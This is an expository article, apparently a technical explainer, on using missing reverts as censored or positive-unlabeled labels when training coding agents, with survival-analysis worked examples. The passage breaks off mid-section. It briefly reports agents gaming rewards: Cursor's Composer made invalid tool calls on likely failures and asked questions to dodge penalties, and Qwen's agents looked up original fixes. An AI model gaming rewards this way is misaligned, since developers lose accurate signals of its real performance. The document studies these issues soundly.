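# Treating the absence of reverts as censored or positive-unlabeled data when training coding agents

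## What a missing revert says about a commit

A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it read a software project, edit its files, run its tests and submit the result for people to accept or reject. Companies train these agents on scores for their work, and a score could come from the later history of an accepted change. If the team later undoes the change, something was probably wrong with it. If nobody has undone it, the change may be correct or may have a defect that nobody has found yet, and the project's history looks the same in both cases.

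A commit that nobody has reverted may still be faulty, just as a patient with no recorded diagnosis may still be ill. Medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed and usually leave out the ones a patient does not have. Bekker and Davis (2018) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a missing diagnosis therefore does not show that the patient is healthy. The patient may never have gone to a doctor, and some diseases, such as diabetes, often go undiagnosed. Statisticians have methods for such records, but using them to train coding agents is still mostly a proposal.

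### From an agent's change to a revert

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores the current files and their history as a series of commits, each a recorded set of edits. New work usually starts on a branch, a separate line of commits, and reaches the main version only when somebody merges it. On the hosting service GitHub, a contributor requests a merge by opening a pull request, where others can read and comment on the edits.

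In GitHub's description of its own agent, Copilot, someone assigns the agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent works on it, opens a pull request and names that person as reviewer. The reviewer can ask for changes, make them by hand, or approve and merge. For administrators tracking the agent's performance, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* mentions the number of pull requests created, the number merged and the median time to merge, none of which covers what happens after the merge.

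Once the code is in use, a defect can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an agent writes a billing function that miscounts the days in a leap year. The tests pass, the reviewer sees nothing odd, and the function works until the end of February. Then a customer complains, and a programmer has to trace the wrong invoice back to the commit that caused it.

Git's manual describes a revert as a new commit that reverses the effect of earlier ones, "often only a faulty one". Teams also revert sound changes, for instance when they drop a feature. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, the Revert button opens a new pull request, which someone must then merge. A defective commit is therefore reverted only after the defect has shown itself, someone has noticed it and traced it to that commit, and the team has chosen to undo the commit. Many teams repair the code instead. *Who Finishes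 the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) confirmed such repairs for 4.5% of merged agent pull requests within 30 days.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Human pull requests had a revert rate of 11.5%, while the rates for five commercial agents ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan identified reverts by searching the messages of later commits, so these figures miss cases where a programmer removed bad code without describing the change as a revert. The figures also call for caution because results about merged agent code can depend on how they are measured. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran the designs of five published studies on a single dataset and found that a single change in measurement altered the result of each one.

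### Policy, reward and reward model

The policy is the agent's model at a given training checkpoint. Given a task and what the agent has read and done so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. Training changes these probabilities.

A reward is a number assigned to one attempt at a task, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In the simplest loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current policy writes a solution, a computer runs the task's tests, and the reward is the fraction that pass.

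When no test can supply a score, or the score would arrive too late, developers can train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the score of a piece of work. The reward model learns from examples that already have scores. If those scores are systematically wrong, the reward model learns the error, and the policy then learns it from the reward model.

A developer could reward each merged commit according to whether anyone reverted it, or use that outcome as the label for training a reward model. Either way, the developer has to decide what reward or label to give a commit that nobody has reverted. The studies of merged code above do not settle this, because they measure what happened to the code without training an agent on it.

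### The defective share among standing commits

Let D be the true state of a commit, with D = 1 if it is defective and D = 0 if it is correct. The discovery time T is the time from merge until someone finds a defect and records it against the commit. A correct commit has no defect to find, so its T is infinite. The follow-up t is the calendar time that someone has watched the commit since its merge. The developer always knows t, but learns T and D only if someone records a defect before follow-up ends.

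Two more quantities describe a whole group of commits:

- π, the defect share, is the proportion of merged commits that are defective, whether or not anyone has found out: π = P(D = 1).
- F(t), the discovery probability, is the chance that a defective commit has been exposed by follow-up t: F(t) = P(T ≤ t | D = 1).

F(t) is a statement about defective commits only. It starts at zero on the day of the merge and can only rise.

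Call a merged commit standing if nobody has so far reverted it or recorded a defect against it, which in symbols is T > t. A commit can be standing because it is correct, and a proportion 1 − π of all commits are. It can also be standing because it is defective and its defect is still hidden, which holds for a proportion π(1 − F(t)). Together these make up all the standing commits:

P(T > t) = (1 − π) + π(1 − F(t)) = 1 − πF(t)

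The defective share among standing commits is the hidden part divided by the total:

P(D = 1 | T > t) = π(1 − F(t)) / (1 − πF(t))

Suppose a team merges 1,000 commits on the same day and 200 of them are defective, so π = 0.2. That rate is plausible. *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) used the histories of ten open-source projects in which between 17% and 28% of commits were defective, although those histories end in early 2018, before coding agents existed.

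Suppose also that discovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, so that F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/90). Every hidden defect then has about a 1 in 90 chance of being discovered on any given day, however long it has already been there (a constant hazard). Assume too that every discovery leads to an immediate revert and that nobody reverts a correct commit. Real projects violate both assumptions, but under them a defective commit lacks a revert only because its defect hasn't been discovered yet.

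| Follow-up | F(t) | Reverted | Standing | Standing and defective | Defective share among standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At merge | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 14 days | 14.4% | 29 | 971 | 171 | 17.6% |
| 30 days | 28.3% | 57 | 943 | 143 | 15.2% |
| 90 days | 63.2% | 126 | 874 | 74 | 8.4% |
| 180 days | 86.5% | 173 | 827 | 27 | 3.3% |

Two weeks without a revert is very weak evidence that a commit is sound. The defective share of unreverted commits falls only from 20% to 17.6% in that time. A rule that gave full reward to every commit unreverted at day 14 would reward 171 of the 200 defective ones. The same rule applied at day 180 would wrongly reward only 27, but the developer would have to wait half a year to use it.

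The effect of waiting is easier to see in odds. At merge, the odds that a commit is defective are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Going until time t without a revert multiplies those odds by 1 − F(t). At 90 days that factor is 0.37, so the odds fall to about 0.09, which corresponds to the 8.4% probability in the table. If F(t) is small because the code is new or hardly anyone runs it, the factor is close to one and the developer learns almost nothing from the absence of a revert.

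Software engineers who build defect predictors also face this delay, which they call verification latency. The tool that Sahar and colleagues built warns programmers about risky commits, and it must learn from past commits whose labels arrive late. It holds each new commit in a queue for 90 days. If someone links a defect to the commit in that time, the tool labels it buggy. Otherwise, it labels the commit clean, and changes the label if a defect turns up later. Applied to the 1,000 commits, this procedure would label 874 clean on day 90, 74 of them wrongly. By day 180, it would have corrected 47 of those 74 labels.

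The table requires values for π and F(t), and a real team knows neither. On day 90 the team can see 126 reverts among 1,000 commits, so it can estimate that πF(t) is about 0.126. In the running example, those reverts come from 200 defective commits, of which 63% have been reverted. A project with 400 defective commits and a discovery probability of 32% would show the same 126 reverts, but 274 of its 874 standing commits would be defective, or 31% instead of 8.4%. Bekker and Davis show more generally that the labelled fraction of a dataset is the true share of the class multiplied by the chance that a member of it gets a label, so one can be calculated only if the other is known. Separating π from F(t) therefore takes outside information or an assumption, however carefully the team counts reverts.

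The running example also uses an exponential curve for convenience. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes arriving within 30 days of a merge came in the first week. In the example, only about a quarter of the first 30 days' discoveries come that early. The comparison is rough because fixes are not reverts, but it suggests that discovery starts faster and then slows down more than the example allows. The slowdown could mean that few defects are left or that the remaining ones are hard to run into, and we can't tell which from the dates of the fixes.

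### Censored or unlabelled

There are two established ways to treat a standing commit without calling it correct.

One way to interpret a missing revert is to treat the commit as a right-censored observation, meaning that it is known only to have had no event up to the end of observation. Researchers already describe agent code in these terms. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did so for lines of code in 182 repositories. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, started the clock for each line at its merge and censored every line that was still unmodified on December 31, 2025. The event in both studies is a modification of the line, which can happen for harmless reasons. Neither study takes the further step of making the discovery of a defect the event and using the result as a training signal. This interpretation takes the length of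 follow-up into account, so a commit that has stood for 180 days counts as better evidence of correctness than one that has stood for 14, whereas a bare label of "not reverted" would treat them alike.

A commit that has not been reverted can also be treated as an unlabeled example, in the sense of positive-unlabeled learning, where the learner has some examples of one known class and a remainder that mixes both classes. Here the known class is the commits that someone has found to be defective, and the remainder is all the commits that have not been reverted. This approach adds information from the content of the commits, because a model can compare the unreverted commits with the known defective ones and estimate which are more likely to be defective too.

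In positive-unlabeled learning, "positive" means only the class that has labels, and Bekker and Davis introduce the word as a convention for one of two classes. Here, the positive commits are the defective ones. Defect prediction uses the word the same way, so a true positive for Sahar and colleagues is a buggy commit that the tool correctly flagged. People who train agents, however, tend to use "positive" for good work that should earn a high reward. An engineer who fed labels from one field into code written for the other could end up rewarding the agent for its defects. Calling commits "defective" or "correct" avoids the confusion.

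## The case for counting surviving code as correct

The simplest way to label a commit that hasn't been reverted is to call it correct. A developer picks a window, say two weeks, and gives a reward of 1 to every merged commit that nobody has reverted by then and 0 to the rest. This rule labels commits with hidden defects as correct, 171 of them in the example of 1,000 commits. Companies still train agents on similar signals, and they have good reasons.

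### Cheap, real and fast

Tests are the usual alternative, and they take work to prepare. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba builds a test-based reward with software that takes a merged pull request, separates the tests from the repair, restores the project to its earlier state, and checks that the tests fail before the repair and pass after it. A second model then screens out tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests check something else. Agents still passed some tasks without solving the problem, for example by looking up the original repair. On three benchmarks, the agent passed 28.57% of tasks by cheating. The team cut this to 0.56% by adding a quality judge and monitoring the agent's behaviour.

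Looking for reverts requires only the project's history, and a merge gives a label even sooner. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents, of which people had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for Copilot.

Labels from real projects also reflect things that tests leave out. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that two solutions can pass the same tests even though one is needlessly complex or changes code the agent wasn't asked to touch. A reviewer might rewrite that one or refuse to merge it. Simulating that reviewer is hard. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say of their own training at Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in agents,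 that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Mistakes in the label matter less if the developer only wants to know which of two policies is better. A policy with defect share π earns an average reward of 1 − πF(t) under the simple rule. Suppose an old checkpoint has a defect share of 20% and a new one has 15%. After 14 days, when F(t) is 14.4%, their average rewards are 0.971 and 0.978. The label has missed most of the defects, but the better checkpoint still has the higher average reward because the label missed the same fraction for both.

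The gap is small with a 14-day window, so the developer needs about 3,800 commits from each checkpoint for it to be twice its standard error. A 90-day window would reduce that to about 790, and perfect knowledge of every commit's true state would reduce it to about 460. But a company with millions of users can collect 3,800 commits very quickly, so it would get its answer much sooner with the noisy 14-day label than with the cleaner 90-day one.

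A short window also keeps the training data on-policy, meaning that the data come from the same checkpoint that the developer is training. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the standard formula for improving a policy averages over actions that the policy itself took, so after an update it no longer applies directly to the old actions. Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, or about 67 during a 14-day wait and 432 during a 90-day wait. By the time a label arrived, the checkpoint that wrote the code would be long out of date.

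### What the argument assumes

The case for the simple label rests on three premises:

1. Serious defects surface within the window.
2. When someone discovers a defect, the discovery leaves a trace that the developer counts.
3. The errors that remain are unrelated to whatever the developer is comparing.

How much missed defects matter depends on how the developer uses the label. When comparing the averages of two checkpoints, the developer can tolerate many missed defects as long as the label misses the same fraction for both. The developer can tolerate fewer when using individual commits as examples of good code, because the agent is then trained to imitate any defects they contain.

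The comparison can fail when the label's errors depend on which checkpoint wrote the code. Suppose the new checkpoint has a defect share of 25% instead of 15%, but its defects are harder to spot, so teams discover only 10% of them in the first 14 days. Its revert rate is then 2.5%, against 2.9% for the old checkpoint. The worse checkpoint therefore looks better under the simple label, and collecting more commits only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

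Each of the main difficulties with the simple label attacks one of these premises.

| Difficulty | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| The window closes while most defects are still hidden | Serious defects surface within the window |
| Time passes, but hardly anyone runs the code | Serious defects surface within the window |
| Some defects never come to light, however long the team waits | Serious defects surface within the window |
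| Evidence of a defect arrives after the agent has already trained on the commit | Serious defects surface within the window |
| The team repairs, rewrites or deletes the code instead of reverting it | Discovery leaves a trace that the developer counts |
| Some kinds of defect are easier to find, so the known ones are not typical | Remaining errors are unrelated to the comparison |
| Training rewards the agent for defects that people are slow to notice | Remaining errors are unrelated to the comparison |

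### User reactions as rewards at Cursor

Cursor's first system of this kind had a simpler task than judging commits. Tab, the editor's autocomplete model, suggests edits as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor could collect the data for each training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

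Cursor wanted to increase how often programmers accept its suggestions, so each label is complete almost as soon as the suggestion appears. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, in which the software records a rejection if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. Nothing that happens later could show that this label was wrong, because the label means only that the programmer did not accept the suggestion in time.

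Cursor comes closer to treating surviving code as good code when it trains Composer, its coding agent, which makes larger changes. Jackson and colleagues call the method real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor releases a checkpoint to its users, collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from their sessions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs evaluations to check that nothing has become worse, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

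Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post does not specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor's post also does not disclose how long an edit must remain in the codebase to count as persisting. The nearest clue is a remark that Composer usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor has separately presented a usage statistic on accepted AI-written lines that are still present after 60 minutes, but the post does not connect that interval to the training signal. The post does not give the reward formula either. It says that part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, so Cursor may reward persistence or only measure it.

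A programmer can see within an hour that the agent misunderstood the request, but the leap-year defect in the billing function would take far longer to appear. An edit that lasts an hour is also weaker evidence that it is correct if nobody has read it. According to Cursor data reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers who let agents commit code without checking it by hand rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

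The A/B test partly protects against this problem. If users of both versions check their code equally rarely, careless checking can't explain why edits from one version persist more often. Dissatisfied follow-ups also fell as persistence rose, which is reassuring. But neither measure would detect a version whose defects are simply harder to see.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a good defence against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a real user with a job to finish will complain. The paper describes a case from Composer's training in which Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed command to read a file or run a program). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded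 examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that its editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

Both cases bear on the premise that the remaining errors are unrelated to the comparison, because the missing or lenient labels fell on tasks where the agent was likely to do badly, and training strengthened that pattern. Cursor could catch both because broken tool calls and a falling edit rate show up in its logs immediately. A defect that appears three months after the merge would leave no such sign during a five-hour cycle.

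### The OpenHands critic

Researchers at OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, have published a much fuller account of a survival label. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a critic, a model that reads a record of the agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. The critic can serve as a reward model.

They divide each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. They then look for the commits that came from the segment and measure how much of that code is in the final version of the pull request:

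survival of a segment = its lines in the final merged diff / all the lines it added or modified

The final merged diff is the complete set of changes the pull request makes to the project. If an agent writes 200 lines in a segment and 150 of them are still in the diff when the team merges it, the segment's survival is 0.75. If the user discards all 200 before the merge, its survival is 0.

"Survival" here is measured only up to the merge. The leap-year function would score 1 if the reviewer changed nothing, and would keep that score even after the customer complained and the team reverted it. In the running example's terms, the follow-up is zero days and F(t) is zero. The label records only whether people accepted the agent's lines unchanged.

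Only 5,349 of the 151,837 segments (about 4%) have even this limited survival label, and 9,750 (about 6%) have a label for whether the pull request was merged. Many segments produce no commit, and Wang and colleagues leave a segment unlabelled when they can't tell which commits belong to it. To use the rest, they had a language model mark each segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, a misunderstood request, or a user asking the agent to undo its work. The critic learns to predict these features, which they call rubrics, along with success.

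Wang and colleagues preferred survival to merge because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and people may repair the agent's code before merging it. A merge label gives every segment the same credit. Such help is common enough to matter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, among 717 agent pull requests inspected by hand, 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

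The critics' results appear below. AUC is the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests. Two Claude models each made four attempts at every problem, and the critic picked one of the eight. The percentages cover only the 148 problems where some attempts passed and others failed.

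| Critic's training label | Rubrics in training | AUC on real-world data | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | No | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge | Yes | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | No | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival, counting only 100% as success | Yes | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Benchmark tests only | – | 0.48 for merge, 0.45 for survival | 45.6% |
| None (random choice) | – | 0.50 | 57.9% |

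The critic trained only on benchmark data did no better than chance on real projects, which is good evidence that real use contains information that tests lack. More surprisingly, the critic also did worse than random choice on SWE-bench itself.

The advantage of survival over merge is less clear. Wang and colleagues emphasise the AUC of 0.69 for survival against 0.58 for merge, but they scored each critic on the label it had learned to predict. The comparison therefore shows that their best survival critic predicted survival better than the merge critic predicted merges, not which label is closer to correctness. Without the rubrics, the AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 against 0.64. Choosing among attempts on SWE-bench is a fairer comparison, because both critics' choices face the same tests. Survival leads there by 6.5 points without rubrics, but with them it leads by only 1.7 points, which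 is two or three problems out of 148.

The rubrics make the larger difference. With them, choosing attempts with the survival critic raised the solve rate by 15.9 percentage points over choosing at random, which would come to a little under five points across all 500 problems. Stopping at the first attempt that scored above a threshold did slightly better, with a gain of 17.7 points, and took an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight.

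Wang and colleagues came closest to treating surviving code as correct when they also used survival to choose training examples for an agent. They trained an existing model to imitate 3,673 segments with a survival of 1, and it then solved 252 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, up from 233. The model solved 231 when trained on an equal number of random segments, and 239 when trained on segments with high critic scores.

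Code that survives to the merge seems to make better training material than a random sample. But the random sample came from the whole dataset, where most segments have no attributable commit. Some of the gain may come from choosing segments in which the agent finished something and a team used it, whether or not every line survived. The benchmark gain of 19 problems also doesn't measure how many defects the agent would leave in merged code.

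One result in the paper raises doubts about the simple label. On SWE-bench, attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than other attempts. In the real-world data the difference was one point, too small to distinguish from chance. Incomplete implementations showed the same contrast. Users may have repaired these problems in later messages, or the flaws may have gone unnoticed. If they went unnoticed, the label misses the kind of carelessness that leads to hidden defects. Wang and colleagues treat survival as a noisy learning signal, not as proof of correctness.

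### Merged patches as reference answers

A merged commit can also serve as the answer an agent is trained to reproduce. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *SWE-RL*. They collected 24 million pull requests, keeping only merged ones, filtered them down to about 11 million, and from these selected pull requests that fix a reported bug. The policy reads the bug report and the relevant files, then writes its own set of edits, or patch. A patch in the wrong format gets −1. Any other patch gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matches the merged patch.

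This method avoids having to run any code. The trained 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues believed was the best result reported at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. It also improved on tasks outside the training data, including mathematics.

The method treats a merge as proof that the patch is right. Wei and colleagues describe filters that remove pull requests by bots, empty changes and extremely large ones, but not pull requests that were later reverted. If the project merged a defective patch, the policy earns the highest reward for copying the defect, and a correct patch written differently earns less. The result on SWE-bench suggests that most of the merged patches were good enough to learn from. But the score comes from the benchmark's tests, so it can't show whether the policy also learned the kinds of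 defects that tests and reviewers miss.

### Newer systems

No published system appears to train a coding agent on reverts or defects recorded after the merge. Work on rewards has mostly focused on getting better signals before the merge. For example, *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* still bases the reward on tests, then uses a grader to shift credit among passing solutions according to their quality.

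The Qwen Team's work on user feedback is more relevant to commits that have not been reverted, because the team had to decide how to interpret replies that showed neither approval nor disapproval. The team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant and used a language model to infer from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% showed disapproval and 3.5% showed approval. The team observes that users who get what they want usually move on to the next task. A neutral reply is therefore some evidence of success, much as a missing revert is.

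The team nevertheless did not count neutral rounds as successes. It trained the agent to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, but used neutral responses only as ordinary text to imitate. An agent trained this way solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one that imitated all responses equally. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. The team did not report results for a version that counted every neutral round as approval, so the gain could come mainly from learning what the engineers disliked.

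## Right-censoring and hazard models

The Qwen Team treated all neutral replies alike, but unreverted commits differ in how long they have stood. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, uses these durations. Most of its methods come from medicine, where the event is often a death and many patients are still alive when the study ends.

For commits, the event is a revert. As in the running example, we assume that every discovery leads to an immediate revert and that nobody reverts a correct commit.

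### The survival function and the hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a merged commit is still standing at follow-up t:

S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − πF(t)

The hazard h(t) is the rate at which reverts occur among the commits still standing at t. If 950 commits of the same age are standing on Monday morning and the team reverts two of them that day, the hazard is about 2/950, or 0.2% a day. The 950 leaves out any commit that the team reverted the week before. If f(t) is the density of revert times, meaning how thickly the reverts fall around time t, then

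h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

A model of the hazard also gives the survival function, S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the merge to time t (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025, *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis*).

The hazard for a group of commits can fall even when no individual commit becomes safer with age. In the running example, each hidden defect has a constant hazard of 1/90, or 1.1% a day, but the hazard across all merged commits starts at 0.22% a day and falls to 0.09% by day 90. It falls because defective commits leave the group over time, so a growing share of the remaining commits are correct.

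A commit that has not been reverted is right-censored, because any revert would come after the period observed so far. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* lists the usual reasons for such incomplete records: researchers lose contact with someone, another event intervenes, or too little time has passed. The last reason applies to most recent commits.

### The likelihood of a standing commit

Statisticians usually fit a survival model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) derive the likelihood for censored data in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*. Let C be the follow-up at which observation of a commit ends. The developer sees whichever of T and C comes first, and knows which it was.

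- If the team reverts a commit at time t, then T = t and observation had not ended before t. The probability is f(t) × P(C ≥ t).
- If a commit is standing when observation ends at time t, then T > t and C = t. The probability is S(t) × P(C = t).

Multiplying the two parts is legitimate only if T and C are independent. The parts that involve C contain nothing about reverts, so they drop out when fitting a model of T. Since f(t) = h(t)S(t), each commit contributes

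L = h(t)S(t) if reverted at t, and L = S(t) if standing at t

The likelihood term for a reverted commit has two factors because the commit survived until time t and was then reverted, while the term for a commit that still stands has only the survival factor.

Suppose a reward model gives a commit that has not been reverted a probability p of being defective, and let F(t) be the probability that a defect comes to light by time t. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, treating the commit as censored gives −log(1 − pF(t)), while labeling it correct gives −log(1 − p). The simple label is the special case F(t) = 1, where every defect has already come to light.

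For p = 0.2 and a commit that has stood for 14 days, the censored loss is 0.029 and the simple loss is 0.223. The slopes, which determine the training updates, differ even more, with the simple loss pushing p down more than eight times as hard. By day 180, the two slopes are almost the same. On the day of the merge, F(t) is zero, so the censored loss is flat and the commit doesn't change p. This is correct because there has been no time to observe a revert.

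The censored loss in this form needs a value for F(t), which developers cannot estimate from revert counts alone. Fitting h(t) directly avoids this problem, but the model then predicts reverts rather than defects.

### Five commits by hand

Suppose a team has merged five commits. It reverted one after 10 days and another after 40 days. It has not reverted the other three, which it has followed for 20, 60 and 70 days. What share of commits survives past day 40?

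Three of the five commits remain unreverted, so the raw surviving share is 60%. This overstates survival at day 40 because it counts a commit that has been observed for only 20 days. Excluding that commit gives two of four, or 50%, which understates survival.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate goes through the commit ages at which reverts occurred, from youngest to oldest. At each age, it multiplies the running product by the share of at-risk commits that were not reverted at that age.

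| Day | Commits at risk | Reverts | Share getting past the day | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.533 |

The 20-day commit is in the denominator on day 10 but not on day 40. In effect, the method gives it the same two-in-three chance of getting past day 40 as the commits the team was still watching, so the estimate is (2 + 2/3)/5, which is again 0.533. The estimate is very rough because there are so few commits, and its standard error is about 0.25.

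Kaplan–Meier makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. A simpler model assumes a constant hazard, λ. The joint likelihood of the five commits is λ² × exp(−200λ), because there are two reverts and the follow-ups add up to 10 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 70 = 200 commit-days. The likelihood is highest at λ = 2/200, or 1% a day. The 200 commit-days include the follow-up time of the three commits that weren't reverted.

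The constant-hazard model puts survival past day 40 at e^(−0.4), or 0.67, which is higher than the Kaplan–Meier estimate because the model spreads the two reverts evenly over all 200 commit-days. It also predicts that the team will eventually revert every commit, since survival under a constant hazard keeps falling toward zero. That is implausible for a team whose code is mostly correct, so the model suits short follow-up periods better than long ones.

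### The Cox model

So far every commit has had the same risk. The Cox model lets the hazard depend on features x of the commit, such as which agent wrote it:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all commits share, and it can vary over time in any way. The feature multiplies this baseline by exp(β), the hazard ratio. If agent A has a hazard ratio of 2 relative to agent B, then among commits of the same age that are still in place, the team reverts A's at twice the rate of B's.

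The fitting method doesn't need to estimate h₀(t), because the baseline cancels out. For each revert, it computes the probability that that commit, rather than another at risk at the same age, would be the one reverted. This probability is exp(βx) for that commit divided by the sum of exp(βx) over all the commits at risk. In the five-commit example, five commits are at risk on day 10 and three on day 40.

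In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues used Cox models to compare agent and human code within the same repository, counting any modification of a line as the event. When they weighted every pull request equally, they found a hazard ratio of 0.83, so agent lines were modified at a rate about 17% lower. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every line equally. They illustrate why with an invented repository where one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. As a result, 91% of the lines change but only 1% of the pull requests do.

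The choice of unit also matters because a likelihood multiplies the contributions of separate units as if they were independent. In their later study, Rahman and colleagues ran 22 versions of the comparison across repositories for the agent Devin. They found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 versions when they treated lines as independent, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Commits have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a team may revert ten commits after discovering one bad design.

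Cox's assumption of a constant hazard ratio is also restrictive because, as Kvamme and Borgan point out, the model cannot produce survival curves that cross. Curves from two agent checkpoints could easily cross. In the earlier example, the new checkpoint has more defects than the old one (25% against 20%), and they are harder to spot. If they take 133 days on average to discover instead of 90, the new checkpoint has the lower revert rate until about day 112 and the higher one afterwards. A single hazard ratio would average the two periods, so the result would depend on how long the developer had waited.

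### One prediction per period

A neural network can drop the assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. In *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks*, Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2018) divide follow-up into periods and have the network predict a separate hazard for each. The hazard for a period is the probability that the event happens in it, given that it has not happened before. For a reward model, the input would be the task and the agent's edits, and each output would be the probability of a revert in one period, such as the probability that a commit not reverted by day 30 will be reverted by day 60.

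Each commit becomes one training row for every period in which it was at risk. With 30-day periods, the five commits become these rows:

| Commit | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted on day 10 | Yes | – | – |
| Standing at day 20 | No | – | – |
| Reverted on day 40 | No | Yes | – |
| Standing at day 60 | No | No | – |
| Standing at day 70 | No | No | Left out |

Unlike the simple label, this approach leaves some periods blank. The commit with 20 days of follow-up gets a "no" for the first period and no label for the later ones. Kvamme and Borgan show that the censored likelihood for such data equals binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no predictions, summed over the rows. An engineer can therefore keep the usual training code and change only how the rows are made.

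Without any features, the best prediction for each period is its share of "yes" rows, which is 1/5 for the first and 1/3 for the second. The chance of surviving both is 4/5 × 2/3, which is again 0.533. The third period has no usable rows, so the data provide no estimate for it.

According to *Survival stacking* (2021), counting a unit that was censored midway through a period may overestimate survival, and leaving it out underestimates survival. The table includes a commit in a period if the team watched it for at least half of that period. The 20-day commit is therefore included in the first period, but the 70-day commit is left out of its last period, when it was watched for only ten days. Dropping the 20-day commit's row as well would have raised the first hazard to 1/4 and lowered the survival estimate to 0.50.

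Piller and colleagues avoid the rule by assuming a constant hazard within each period and dividing the number of events by the exact time at risk. The first period has one revert in 120 commit-days, and the second has one in 70. The same calculation works if the denominator measures how much people used the code instead of how many days passed.

Kvamme and Borgan compared several versions of these networks on simulated data, with 37% of the training cases censored. Predicting hazards worked slightly better than predicting the distribution of event times directly, but the size of the training set and the number of periods mattered much more than this choice. Networks trained on small datasets predicted better with few periods. Placing the boundaries so that estimated survival falls by the same amount in each period also helped. In the running example, four such periods covering 180 days would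 end at about days 22, 51, 94 and 180.

Their real datasets held between 1,904 and 8,873 patients, with 32% to 86% of the cases censored. Commit data would be sparser, with only 29 reverts to learn from after 14 days in the running example. These models have worked well on patient data, but the proposal to use one as a reward model for a coding agent would need its own test.

### Weights for a fixed horizon

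A developer may want a single label, such as whether the team reverted the commit within 90 days. The label is unknown until the commit is either reverted or has gone 90 days without a revert.

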